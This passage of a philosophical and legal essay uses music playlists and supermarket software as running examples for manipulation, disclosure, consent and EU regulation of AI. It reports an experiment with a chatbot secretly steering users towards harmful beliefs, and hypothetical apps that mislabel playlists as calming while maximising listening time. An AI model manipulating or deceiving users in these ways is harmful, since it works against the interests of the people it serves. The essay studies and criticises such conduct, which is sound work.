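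This view does not cover effects that nobody intended. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron, whose account would narrow that gap. She holds that people can manipulate others without knowing it, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. On her account, the manager would be manipulative if she told the software to lengthen visits and never asked how it did so.

### Who answers for an effect nobody planned

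Suppose the supermarket's software settles on a song that keeps lonely customers in the shop longer. The company that sold the software didn't know about the song, and the manager asked only for longer visits. Klenk (2025) is right that AI of this kind redistributes responsibility rather than removing it, and sometimes makes it harder to see.

The manager and the software company could have predicted that something like this might happen, though probably not the particular song. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media companies have had to intervene to stop their software from promoting angry posts and clickbait. Other causes may have contributed to the spread of such posts, but a company that now sets software to maximise the length of visits has had fair warning that the software may do so in unpleasant ways.

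Suppose the manager, instead of using software, tells a salesman to sell more and doesn't ask how, and he finds that he does best with recently widowed people. He is to blame for exploiting them, and she is to blame for not asking. His blame doesn't reduce hers. If she replaces him with software that finds the same customers, her responsibility stays the same, and nobody takes over his. The customers lose someone who might have felt ashamed and stopped, or told her. Since she has removed that safeguard, she has more reason to check for herself.

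Checking may be difficult. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies may tailor what people see so finely that they can't monitor all the versions. That is a weak excuse, because a company chooses how many versions to make and should make fewer if it can't check them all.

The law doesn't always wait for proof of intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, a trader in the United States must intend to manipulate a market to break the rules against it, but in Britain intent is not required. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent either, though courts still treat it as important evidence. (Some writers would define AI manipulation by its effects alone, which would hold machines to a stricter standard than most accounts apply to people.)

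Some effects are nobody's fault. The app might play a song that Tom last heard at his father's funeral, when nothing in its records could have revealed this. Maya could make the same mistake, and she would apologise and take the song off the playlist. The company owes Tom something similar. It should at least give him a way to report what happened and some assurance that the song won't come back.

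Blame also changes as people learn more. If the manager reads in March that the song keeps lonely customers in the shop and still plays it in April, she can no longer say that nobody planned the effect.

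## Whether telling listeners makes the influence acceptable

The supermarket manager could put up a sign by the door explaining that she plays slow music in the afternoons because it makes people stay longer. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think, she would no longer be manipulating customers who read the sign. The sign also seems fairer, because people who know about an influence can try to resist it. But they may not succeed, and they may not need the sign to try.

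### What the manager could disclose

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish three sorts of fact about a nudge. In the shop, they are:

- Slow music is playing (an environmental fact).
- Slow music tends to make people stay longer (an effect fact).
- Someone chose it for that reason (a nudger fact).

Customers can hear the tempo, but they can't hear what effect it has or why it was chosen. They may know that shops use music to influence people without knowing whether this shop is doing it this afternoon. Writers on nudges disagree about how much people should be able to know. Some want governments to disclose that they try to exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and a general announcement might be enough for that. Bovens wants a watchful person to be able to recognise each nudge.

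Suppose software picks the music, and it picks an old ballad because customers stayed longer on the days it played. Nobody chose the ballad for that reason, so an accurate sign would have to say that the manager chose software that plays whatever keeps customers there longest. Customers might find this sign more alarming than the one about slow music, and it would be less useful to them because they wouldn't know which songs to be wary of. But it is more likely to be true, at least if the software has run enough trials, because the sign about slow music is based on a theory about tempo that has a mixed record in field experiments.

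### Four kinds of transparency

De Marco and Douglas also separate four things that people mean when they call a nudge transparent.

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | The manager's slow music | The software's selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The influencer would be able or willing to defend the policy openly | Yes, if she would explain it to anyone who asked | Yes for the policy, but she may not know why a given song works |
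| Actual disclosure | The influencer informs people | Only if she puts up the sign | A general sign is possible, but one about each song would soon be out of date |
| Hypothetical awareness | A watchful person could easily find out | Perhaps, if she has heard of research on tempo | Only if the songs have something in common that people can hear |
| Actual awareness | The person influenced knows | Few customers do | Probably even fewer do |

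Thaler and Sunstein's best-known test forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not or would not defend to its own citizens, but it doesn't require the government to tell them about the policy. A test like this might stop the manager from doing anything she would be embarrassed to explain, but a customer who never asks would learn nothing. A streaming company could also disclose its methods to journalists but not to listeners. That wouldn't help Tom notice anything, but it could help the public hold the company to account, which matters more when the company reaches millions of people.

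Maya's note makes Tom aware of what she is doing. The label on the app's playlist seems to do the same, but only if the objective is his mood. If the company has changed the objective to minutes listened without telling him, Tom has a false belief about why he is hearing these songs, and he could listen closely to all of them without discovering it.

### Whether people must know about an influence to resist it

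Many writers think nudges should be transparent because people should be able to resist them. De Marco and Douglas set out the argument like this:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. It is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. She can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Most defenders hold a milder version of step 1, that there is a strong reason against using a nudge that is hard to resist. Step 3 is nearly true by definition if transparency means hypothetical awareness. De Marco and Douglas reject step 2. Many writers accept it, including Saghai, whose test of resistibility requires that people can notice the pressure on them.

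Their counterexample is set in a company canteen. Giovanni, the chief executive, wants his staff to buy the more expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he gets the canteen workers to put them at eye level and doesn't tell the office staff. Jacob has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and takes that. He has no idea that the position of the food could affect his choice, and he couldn't easily have found out. Yet he seems to have resisted the nudge without difficulty.

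One could object that Jacob didn't resist anything, because the snacks never tempted him. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet. The snacks do tempt her, partly because of where they are, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves them. Perhaps she has resisted only her temptation, not the nudge that strengthened it. In that case she could also get rid of the temptation by picturing the chocolate pudding as mud, still without knowing anything about Giovanni's plan.

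A critic could insist that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this kind of resistance wouldn't matter much morally. Suppose a canteen puts salads at eye level, and a diner who has never heard of nudges easily ignores the salads and takes the chips she wanted. She can't have intended to defy the nudge, but that isn't a strong reason against putting the salads there.

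This seems right about food, and a supermarket customer with a bus to catch could be like Jacob. She leaves at ten past four because her bus goes at quarter past, whatever music is playing. But Jacob had a settled policy about snacks, and few people have one about how fast to walk around a supermarket. A customer who doesn't know about the slow music needs something else to go by, such as a bus timetable, if she is to resist it. If she has nothing like that, knowing about the music may be the only thing that would make her check how long she has been there.

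The counterexample is even harder to apply to moods. De Marco and Douglas think someone resists a nudge if she intentionally acts against its purpose. People can intentionally leave a shop, but they can't simply decide not to feel calmer. They can turn the music off, but someone who doesn't know it is making her drowsy has less reason to do so. So although people don't always need to know about an influence to resist it, knowing may matter more with music than with snacks.

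Disclosure can also make an influence harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, and tells them it does so to increase their savings. Staff may treat this as a recommendation from people who know about pensions. Tom might likewise relax more readily if a playlist were labelled as calming for people like him.

### Weaknesses that people know about

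Benn and Lazar deny that manipulation has to be hidden. For them, it involves undermining people's power to decide, for example by preying on their emotions or passing whims, and many human weaknesses affect decisions just as strongly when people know about them. A shopper may know that £9.99 is only a penny less than £10 and still feel she has found a bargain. A customer might read the manager's sign, think it sly, and still slow to the pace of the music.

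They do think an influence can be objectionable, whether or not we call it manipulation, when it conceals a fact that might have made it less effective. The manager can use this to test herself. If slow music stops working once customers have read the sign, it depended on their ignorance, and she should worry about having kept them ignorant. If it goes on working, she is no longer deceiving anyone, but she is still using a weakness that her customers can't switch off, and they could still object to being slowed down.

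### Experiments on disclosure

Researchers have tested whether nudges still work when people are told about them. In a simple design, one group faces a nudge, such as a default on a form, and another group faces the same nudge with a statement explaining it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* pools 117 results from 23 publications that made such comparisons. On average, people were more likely to do what the nudge encouraged when it was transparent. Transparency had no effect on outcomes other than behaviour.

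An earlier version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, concluded only that transparency doesn't make nudges less effective. It also noted that just two of the studies took place in the field and that too many were about defaults. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of this literature, likewise reports fairly consistent evidence that nudges keep their effect when people have a good chance to detect and understand them, but warns that problems with the methods significantly limit the conclusions. A default on an online form is also very different from a slow song in a supermarket.

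Labeling a message as AI-written, which some laws require, doesn't seem to weaken its influence much either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model write arguments for four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and gave 1,601 Americans one argument each. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument.

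Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from a reduction of 1.73 points to an increase of 1.96. So the label probably removed less than a fifth of the effect, and may have removed none of it. Almost 95 per cent of those who saw the label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that arguments full of evidence may persuade people whoever they come from, so a label might do more to weaken personal appeals.

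*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports more mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. In another, disclosure made little difference when the message matched the reader's personality, which is closer to what a personalised playlist does. But people who rate an argument as unpersuasive may still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which how good people thought a political message was didn't reliably predict how much it persuaded them.

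A later study found a much bigger effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. It might, for example, steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag showed them which words were manipulative, how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

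Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Their willingness to act on its advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of its ethics.

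The experiment covered only one session, and participants had to send at least seven messages, whereas in ordinary life they could have left. It also can't show which part of the interface helped. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

Still, the 78 per cent reduction needs explaining, because the other disclosures had so little effect. The label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment identified an author, which gave readers no particular reason to doubt the argument. Many of the nudges concerned the environment, food or health, so people who learned their purpose may well have approved of it. DISARM revealed a purpose that almost nobody would approve of. Perhaps disclosure weakens an influence mainly when people dislike what they learn. This is only a guess, because the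 experiments differ in many other ways.

If the guess is right, Maya loses nothing by sending her note, while the manager might lose some sales by putting up her sign. But the sign may help her customers less than DISARM helped participants. People in that study could argue back, and they disputed the chatbot's claims roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives. Slow music contains no claims to dispute. None of these experiments used music, so they can't show whether a customer who disliked the manager's purpose could keep the music from changing her pace.

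### Asking for the effect

Telling people about an influence is different from getting their agreement to it. Customers who read the sign still need groceries, so walking past it doesn't show that they agree to the music. Tom's asking his app for something calming before bed is better evidence of agreement, because he knows what the music is for and wants it to work. If it works on a weakness he can't switch off, he has more or less asked for that too.

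Tom's request counts as consent only to the extent that he understands what he is asking for. *Chill vibes*, by Campos Valverde and Lupinacci, examines how Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music present their playlists, and finds that the services increasingly promote pseudoscientific ideas about health and self-care. If Tom chooses a playlist because he believes it treats anxiety, and nobody has tested whether it does, his consent rests partly on a claim the company should not have made.

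Tom's request also doesn't cover every way of calming him. Any app needs some data to choose well, and he would hardly be surprised that his app uses the songs he has skipped. He may not expect it to work out from his weekend listening that he has stopped going out. If he types that he needs to relax because he has a job interview tomorrow, he is offering that fact for tonight's playlist, not for the company to use to choose his adverts next week. A reasonable rule would be that the app may use the data he would expect it to use, and should ask before using anything else.

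Tom's request for calming music also doesn't authorise the company to make the playlist less calming for its own benefit. The app gave him the soul record instead of the piano piece, which would have calmed him more, to keep him listening for longer. He might accept that if asked, perhaps because he likes soul or because the app is cheap. But he didn't agree to it by asking for something calming, just as a diner who asks for the freshest fish doesn't agree to the one the kitchen most needs to get rid of. Maya would exceed his request in the same way if she filled the playlist with her cousin's band because the cousin needed listeners.

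Consent also lasts only so long. If Tom asks for calming music on Monday, he hasn't agreed to it on Thursday, when he may need to be alert for another interview. Prompted Playlist can refresh every day, but that seems harmless because the listener still has to press play. It would be different if Tom asked for slower songs once and the app then slipped them into everything he played.

He can also change his mind halfway through an evening. If he starts skipping the slow songs, the company should design the app to stop trying to calm him rather than try a subtler way. This is difficult with music for sleep, because a drowsy listener may not manage to withdraw a request he no longer endorses. He could set a time limit before he starts.

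Tom's flatmate, revising in the next room, can hear everything through the wall but hasn't asked for any of it. The supermarket has this problem with every customer, since the same loudspeakers play to people who would like to slow down and people who wouldn't. If customers voted for slow music, the manager would have some justification for playing it, but those who voted against it still wouldn't have asked for it.

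### Whether software can explain its choices

If Tom asks Maya why she put a certain song third, she can tell him that it was playing in the car on their holiday. That may be true but incomplete, since people don't always know why a song came to mind. The app's makers could show him the exact scores that put the soul record ahead of the piano piece, including how much calm the company would give up for an extra minute of listening. A friend couldn't describe her mixed motives that precisely, and she might not admit to having any.

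But the scores explain only the ranking. Suppose Tom asked why the software expected the soul record to calm him. The honest answer might be that people with similar listening histories had reported feeling calmer after it, and the engineers might have nothing to add. In other cases, the company might have a precise answer but prefer to give a vague one. Benn and Lazar suggest that people would be less likely to click on an advert if they knew they were seeing it because their frequent use of smart scales implied they were dieting, and not simply because of their browsing history.

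Outsiders may not be able to supply the missing explanation. Smith and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to plan each reply before writing it, using at most one tactic, and DISARM drew its disclosures from that plan. Such a plan may not capture everything that shaped a reply, but two of the researchers did badly when they tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was at most 0.11.

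The aim of a playlist is probably harder to recognize than that of a paragraph of advice. The company itself would therefore have to disclose its objective, and it would have the most to lose by doing so when Tom most needs to know.

A good way to do this might be to show Tom what he would have heard under a different objective. DISARM's summary of the conversation includes a note on what a healthier version of the chatbot would have done. A music app could be more exact by ranking the same songs again for calm alone. Tom would see that the piano piece came first, and could listen to it and judge for himself. Maya couldn't so easily work out what she would have chosen if her motives had been different.

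The company would also have to decide when to tell Tom. In interviews before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues found that people used the short tags but rarely used a panel listing everything the chatbot had done, because it was too much to take in. Tom is even less likely to study a panel in bed, and doing so would probably wake him up. The company could show him the other ranking before the music starts or the next morning.

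## Whether AI should be held to a stricter standard than people

Nobody would ask Maya to send Tom a second playlist showing what she would have chosen with purer motives. Asking this of Tom's music app holds it to a higher standard than a friend. If the parity argument is right, that looks unfair, but since the app doesn't mind, it isn't obvious who is being treated unfairly.

### What people get away with

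Christian Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. He starts from how much of this we tolerate from one another. A lawyer may tell a jury she is confident they will find her client innocent when she is not. A car maker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation.

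Tarsney gives two reasons why people do only manageable damage when they mislead each other subtly. First, we expect it and understand people well enough to adjust for it. Second, people are roughly matched in intelligence and ability to communicate, which limits how much anyone can gain by subtle means. It is much easier to cheat someone out of their life savings with outright lies than with carefully selected truths.

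AI may do more harm than a person using the same mild means. It can produce persuasive material in much larger amounts than people can and tailor it to each person. It may also become better at persuading than we are, and we may trust it too much to check what it tells us. Tarsney admits that he follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards. He doubts that rival persuaders will reliably cancel each other out, because one political party might get a better system a few months before the other.

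Some of this applies to music, but customers don't seem to adjust for shop music as they do for advertising, since most of North's wine buyers apparently didn't notice that the accordion music had affected them. If software ever made shop music much more effective, customers wouldn't be used to being suspicious of it, which strengthens the case for a stricter standard.

The claim about skill has more support now than when Tarsney wrote, because AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters. But it did so by producing facts quickly, which doesn't help with choosing songs, so the argument about music has to rest mainly on scale and trust. Tom does trust his app much as Tarsney trusts his maps, since he presses play and puts the phone down.

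### What Tom would endorse with time to think

A stricter standard needs a test, and Tarsney wants one that doesn't depend on whether software has intentions. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in those conditions when:

1. she has in front of her all the available information that is relevant to the choice, and
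2. she has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

Available information means anything humanity as a whole can access, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person understands this information or reasons well, because he wants conditions that researchers could roughly create for real people. She then has to judge what would have been best in her actual circumstances, when she may have been tired and badly informed.

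Suppose that on the night Tom asked for something calming at 11:00, he would have read for a while and turned out the light at 11:30 if he hadn't had the app. Instead, the app played this summer's hit, which barely calmed him, and he was still up at 11:55. If he thought it over properly, he would probably say that 11:30 was better, so the hit was manipulative. The slow piano piece would have had him calm and in bed by 11:15, which he would endorse.

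The old soul record is a harder case. It keeps Tom up until twenty to twelve, but he goes to bed calmer than he would have after reading, and he may well think that was worth ten minutes. If so, the record passes the test. The piano piece would have been better still, but the test only compares the record with what Tom would have done without the app.

Tarsney has a matching test for deception, which works well on a playlist's label. Suppose Tom thinks an hour of this music has a 30 per cent chance of relieving his anxiety, and would say 40 per cent after reading the published trials. A confident label raises his estimate to 80 per cent. His estimate was 10 points too low and is now 40 points too high, so the label is deceptive even though it moved him in the right direction.

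Tarsney's test has an advantage over several definitions of manipulation because it depends on where people end up, not on how they got there. Music gives people few reasons, so under Klenk's account Maya was manipulative, along with everyone else. Under Tarsney's test she is innocent as long as Tom, on reflection, would be glad that she cheered him up. The test also doesn't require manipulation to be covert, so the manager would still be manipulating customers if they read her sign and stayed longer than they would endorse.

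The test also lets the listener decide what is good for him. Suppose Tom would rather spend a week being sad about his job. An app that quietly dropped the sad songs he had asked for would fail the test, even if its makers were sure that cheerfulness was good for him. Tarsney opposes paternalism in AI for now, because it would mean building the beliefs and values of developers or regulators into the systems, but he takes no position on paternalism in general.

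### Where a test for statements fits music badly

Tarsney designed the test for language, and it measures only beliefs and choices, while music mostly changes moods. We could extend the test by asking which mood Tom would endorse, but information and time help much less with that question. Someone unsure about a vaccine can look up its side effects, but Tom can look up very little about whether he should feel brighter by seven o'clock.

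It is also unclear when to ask him. Straight after the bright songs, he may approve of them because they have put him in a good mood. The next day, he may have forgotten how low he was. Thinking calmly and at length is a state of mind too, and people in it may misjudge what they needed on a bad evening.

Another difficulty is that the most relevant facts may not be available in Tarsney's sense. Only the company knows that it expected the piano piece to calm Tom more than the soul record. Even if Tom had read everything on the public internet, he wouldn't know this, and he might endorse the soul record only because he didn't know about the alternative. The obvious fix is to count whatever the influencer knows as available. This seems to me to fit Tarsney's view, since Tarsney already wants companies to disclose much more.

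Effects can also build up. Each playlist might pass on its own even if a year of them leaves Tom with narrower tastes and fewer evenings out. A "statement" can be of any length, so the year's listening could count as one, but nobody knows how Tom would have spent that year without the app.

In one respect, music's effects are easier to test than those of language. Tarsney would ideally measure what people choose with no AI involved, what they choose after exposure to it, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. He thinks this is unrealistic at scale because evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work. A streaming service could do a crude version with little work by leaving the app silent on some nights, chosen at random with Tom's agreement, and asking him the next afternoon whether he was happy with the time he went to bed.

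His main remedy is harder to apply to music. He proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that check other AI systems' output and add context, so that misleading speech always arrives with a reply. He expects them to have a natural advantage, partly because anyone who misleads people usually has to say something false and then stay consistent with it. A slow song makes no claims, so a defensive system has nothing in it to check for falsehood or inconsistency. The only reply would be a faster song, and the shop can't play both at once. A defensive system could still correct the playlist's label, or warn Tom that this app tends to keep people up.

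### Whether a stricter standard is a double standard

If Priya, using her dashboard and Tom's listening records, kept him up until five to twelve, he would lose as much sleep as he does with the app. A rule that stopped the app but let Priya carry on would be hard to defend to him and easy to evade. A supermarket that could not use software to choose slow music could go back to having the manager choose it, and customers would benefit only to the extent that the manager's choices influenced them less, which may be not at all.

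Tarsney's reasons don't really support a rule that distinguishes Priya from the app. He worries about scale, skill and trust, and a person could have all three. But in practice they occur together mostly in AI systems, and rules often cover a whole group because most of its members share some feature. Some countries, for example, set a lower alcohol limit for bus drivers than for other motorists. The limit applies even when the bus is empty, and it isn't generally seen as an insult to bus drivers. On this view, a stricter standard for AI is a rough but convenient rule, and a better one would cover Priya and exempt the AI that worked from three sentences by Tom's sister.

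There are other reasons for treating AI differently, and these do have something to do with its being a machine. Tarsney quotes three from *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Evans and colleagues on standards of honesty for AI:

- AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards than people can, and meet them consistently.
- An AI's right to lie may matter less than a person's, and harsh penalties for its lies may be more acceptable.
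- Checking whether AI complies could be much cheaper, because people can monitor it more closely and automate the checks.

All three apply to playlists, with some adjustment. A company can set its app to give no weight to extra listening time and keep it that way, but a friend can't decide to have pure motives. Tom's sister has an interest in choosing songs for her brother without being monitored. The app has no such interest, though the editors and engineers behind it may have some. The app also records every choice it makes, but checking whether those choices calmed anyone would require records of people's moods, which may reduce listeners' privacy.

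These reasons concern how much we lose by forbidding something and how well a ban would work, and none of them implies that the app does anything worse than a person. So someone could accept the whole parity argument and still want stricter rules for AI, just as someone might think a lie to a friend is as bad as a lie in an advert but want only the lie in the advert to be illegal.

Evans and colleagues also suggest asking the system about its own influence, a check that suits chatbots. One of their questions is whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. Tom could ask a music chatbot whether he will be glad tomorrow that he listened to this playlist. Tarsney likes the idea but doesn't think it is enough. People often have no chance to ask, as with most adverts, and a capable system might answer misleadingly without saying anything false. It might also build up so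 much trust that nobody thinks of asking, and a half-asleep listener is especially unlikely to.

Strict rules also have a drawback, as the hostel example shows. The human curator made 40 willing guests and 2 unwilling guests sleepy. System A did the same to 72 willing and 2 unwilling guests, and system B to 72 willing and 15 unwilling guests.

| Rule for AI curators | System A | System B | Willing guests who grow sleepy |
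|---|---|---|---|
| No unwilling guest may grow sleepy | Banned | Banned | 40, with the human back in charge |
| No more unwilling guests than with the human | Allowed | Banned | 72 |
| No rule | Allowed | Allowed | 72 |

Under the strictest rule, the hostel would go back to its human curator, who makes just as many unwilling guests sleepy as system A does. 32 people would lose a good night, and nobody would be protected. The middle rule would exclude system B and keep the benefit of system A. A somewhat stricter rule might allow only one unwilling guest to be made sleepy. That could push designers to do better than the human, but until they did, the same 32 people would lose out as under a total ban.

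An overly strict rule may do the most harm to people who have no one like Maya to send them a playlist. They can't fall back on the human version, and therapists are scarce. Tarsney's proposals largely avoid this harm. His approach, which he calls "minimal paternalism", mostly requires AI content to come with context and information about its origin, and doesn't ban every potentially misleading use of AI.

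### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is a ban that applies only to AI. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban has four parts in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions.

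First, the ban applies only if somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This excludes the manager who picks her own slow music. It also excludes Maya, and probably still would if she had an AI choose the songs, because the Act's duties for users don't cover purely personal, non-professional activity. The company that made the AI would still have duties.

Second, the system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Hiding a drink's name in a pop song would be a clear attempt at a subliminal technique. Slow music is audible, so it probably isn't subliminal, even though customers don't notice how it affects them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban could therefore cover software that found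 a manipulative song by trial and error.

Third, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A customer slowed down by music can still read the prices, so that music is further from meeting this condition than music that made her drowsy would be.

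Fourth, the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

| What the ban requires | Tom's app, if built to increase minutes listened | The supermarket's software |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system on sale or in use | Yes | Yes |
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguably, if the label says "calming" | Arguably, since the effect is hidden |
| Behaviour distorted by an impaired ability to decide | Doubtful | Doubtful |
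| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No, if he loses forty minutes' sleep | No, if she loses ten minutes |

Neither system seems to break the rule as described, and the last condition is the clearest reason. The European Commission also says in its guidelines that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, since breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the prohibitions are interpreted (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

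So the Act holds AI to a special standard, but not the one Tarsney has in mind. He worries that mild manipulation becomes dangerous when AI does it, and the Act does not restrict mild manipulation unless it is likely to do significant harm.

Harm that builds up is the difficult case. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant accumulated harms, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent those from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. A mood app that the same person listens to every night could do something similar. This would be hard to prove, because people who are becoming depressed may choose sadder music anyway.

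The ban covers groups as well as individuals, and harm to people other than those influenced. It might therefore apply to the streaming service that plays sleepy songs on election night, since the effect is tiny for each listener but large overall. A court would still have to decide whether drowsiness impaired listeners' ability to make an informed decision, and whether a lost vote is significant harm.

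The European Commission also expects AI suppliers to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, where feasible and proportionate. If the supermarket's software caused serious harm, its maker couldn't simply blame the manager for using it.

### What a label would have to contain

The AI Act also imposes transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI. Krook thinks these do too little, because people become attached to chatbots that they know are software, and he cites evidence that labels can even deepen their trust. Such a label wouldn't help Tom, who already knows that an app picks his songs but not what the app is designed to achieve.

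"Bot or not" laws like California's SB 1001 require a label on AI-generated content. Tarsney proposes that such content also carry a record of the exact version of the model that produced it, the prompt, and the model's full output before anyone edited it.

For a playlist, the prompt would correspond to Tom's request together with the company's objective, and the unedited output would be the ranking before anyone promoted a record. If Tom had that ranking, he could see that a record had moved from second place to first after its label accepted lower royalties. Most people can't learn that much about a radio DJ's choices.

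Tarsney concedes that enforcing this would be difficult, particularly if powerful models become widely available. He thinks it would be easier where a few companies control the systems and keep records of the systems' output. Music streaming looks like one of the easier cases, since a handful of large services choose music for many people. The companies would not need to publish every ranking, as long as listeners could ask for their own.

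### Law that treats the manager and her software alike

EU consumer law applies to traders whatever tools they use, with no special rule for manipulative software. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that it still applies fully to AI systems. It doesn't cover Maya, who isn't a trader, but it does cover the manager, whether she picks the songs herself or leaves them to software. The law therefore distinguishes between friends and businesses, which is also the distinction reached in the argument about purposes.

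The main test dates from a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and a proposed EU law would restate it. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a practice is generally unfair if it both falls short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

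This test doesn't require significant harm, so for mild commercial manipulation, the law that treats people and machines alike may be stricter than the law that singles out AI. Effectiveness also matters under the test. If slow music doesn't change the average customer's spending, as the Dutch beauty shops suggest, it doesn't distort anyone's economic behaviour. Software that did make the customer spend more would meet that half of the test, even if it chose from the same records. The other half would probably still protect the supermarket, because playing pleasant music is ordinary practice among honest shops.

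A song is more likely to be unfair if it works on lonely customers. When a practice mainly affects a particularly vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the legal test is how it affects the average member of that group. The proposed version of the law explicitly includes vulnerability due to personal circumstances. The supermarket couldn't then defend the song by pointing out that most customers ignore it.

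The rules on misleading people are a bigger concern for Tom's app. A trader must not conceal its commercial intent, or leave out important information, where this is likely to change a consumer's decision about a transaction. If the app calls a playlist calming but ranks it by minutes listened, the company may be hiding something that would make Tom cancel his subscription. It is less clear whether choosing one playlist counts as a decision about a transaction, though the law defines such decisions widely.

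### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the 2005 directive. Despite its name, the act would also cover physical shops (Jones Day, *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said that people deserve equal protection online and in a physical store (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026).

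Even so, parts of the proposal are stricter about digital products. According to Legal 500, traders could not run online interfaces, "whether auditory or visual", in ways likely to deceive or manipulate people. A digital product that foreseeably encourages excessive or compulsive use would have to let people switch off features such as autoplay. If this covered Tom's app, he could make it stop at the end of a record. But a company could argue, often correctly, that leaving music on in the background is not compulsive.

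The proposal also restricts advertising based on sensitive data, such as health data. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) says the recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, extend this restriction to personalised suggestions, rankings and recommendations. That could stop a service from working out that Tom is depressed and using that knowledge to sell him something. If read too broadly, the restriction might also discourage a service from using what it knows about Tom to make him a playlist he wants, so the courts would have to be careful about what counts as advertising.

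Two other provisions address problems that Tom can't solve alone. Courts and authorities could order a company to reveal how its interface works and how it affects people, which might make the objective public. AI agents that make purchases for people would have to follow rules on conflicts of interest and disclose payments. This provision wouldn't cover the app that picks soul over piano for the company's benefit, because a playlist isn't a purchase, but the conflict of interest is much the same.

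Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) called for an ambitious law in *Digital Fairness Act*, some months before the proposal. They blame manipulative design on businesses that profit from keeping people engaged, and on the gap in power and information between companies and their customers. The argument about this gap resembles Tarsney's point about people being roughly matched, but it doesn't depend on AI. A supermarket chain that had tested its music on a million customers would have the same advantage over the next customer even if people had done all the testing by hand.

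Some members of the European Parliament think the proposal requires too little of companies. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called it a "historic mistake" to offer only an opt-out from addictive features. The Social Democrats want those features off until a user agrees to them, and want non-personalised recommendations by default. Under that rule, Tom would have to turn personalisation on once before his app could use his history. That is a small nuisance for someone who wants to be cheered up, and the rule would protect people who never look at their settings.

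In early December 2026, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Jones Day expects that this may take a long time. In the meantime, the 2005 directive continues to apply to the supermarket, whether a person or an AI picks its music.
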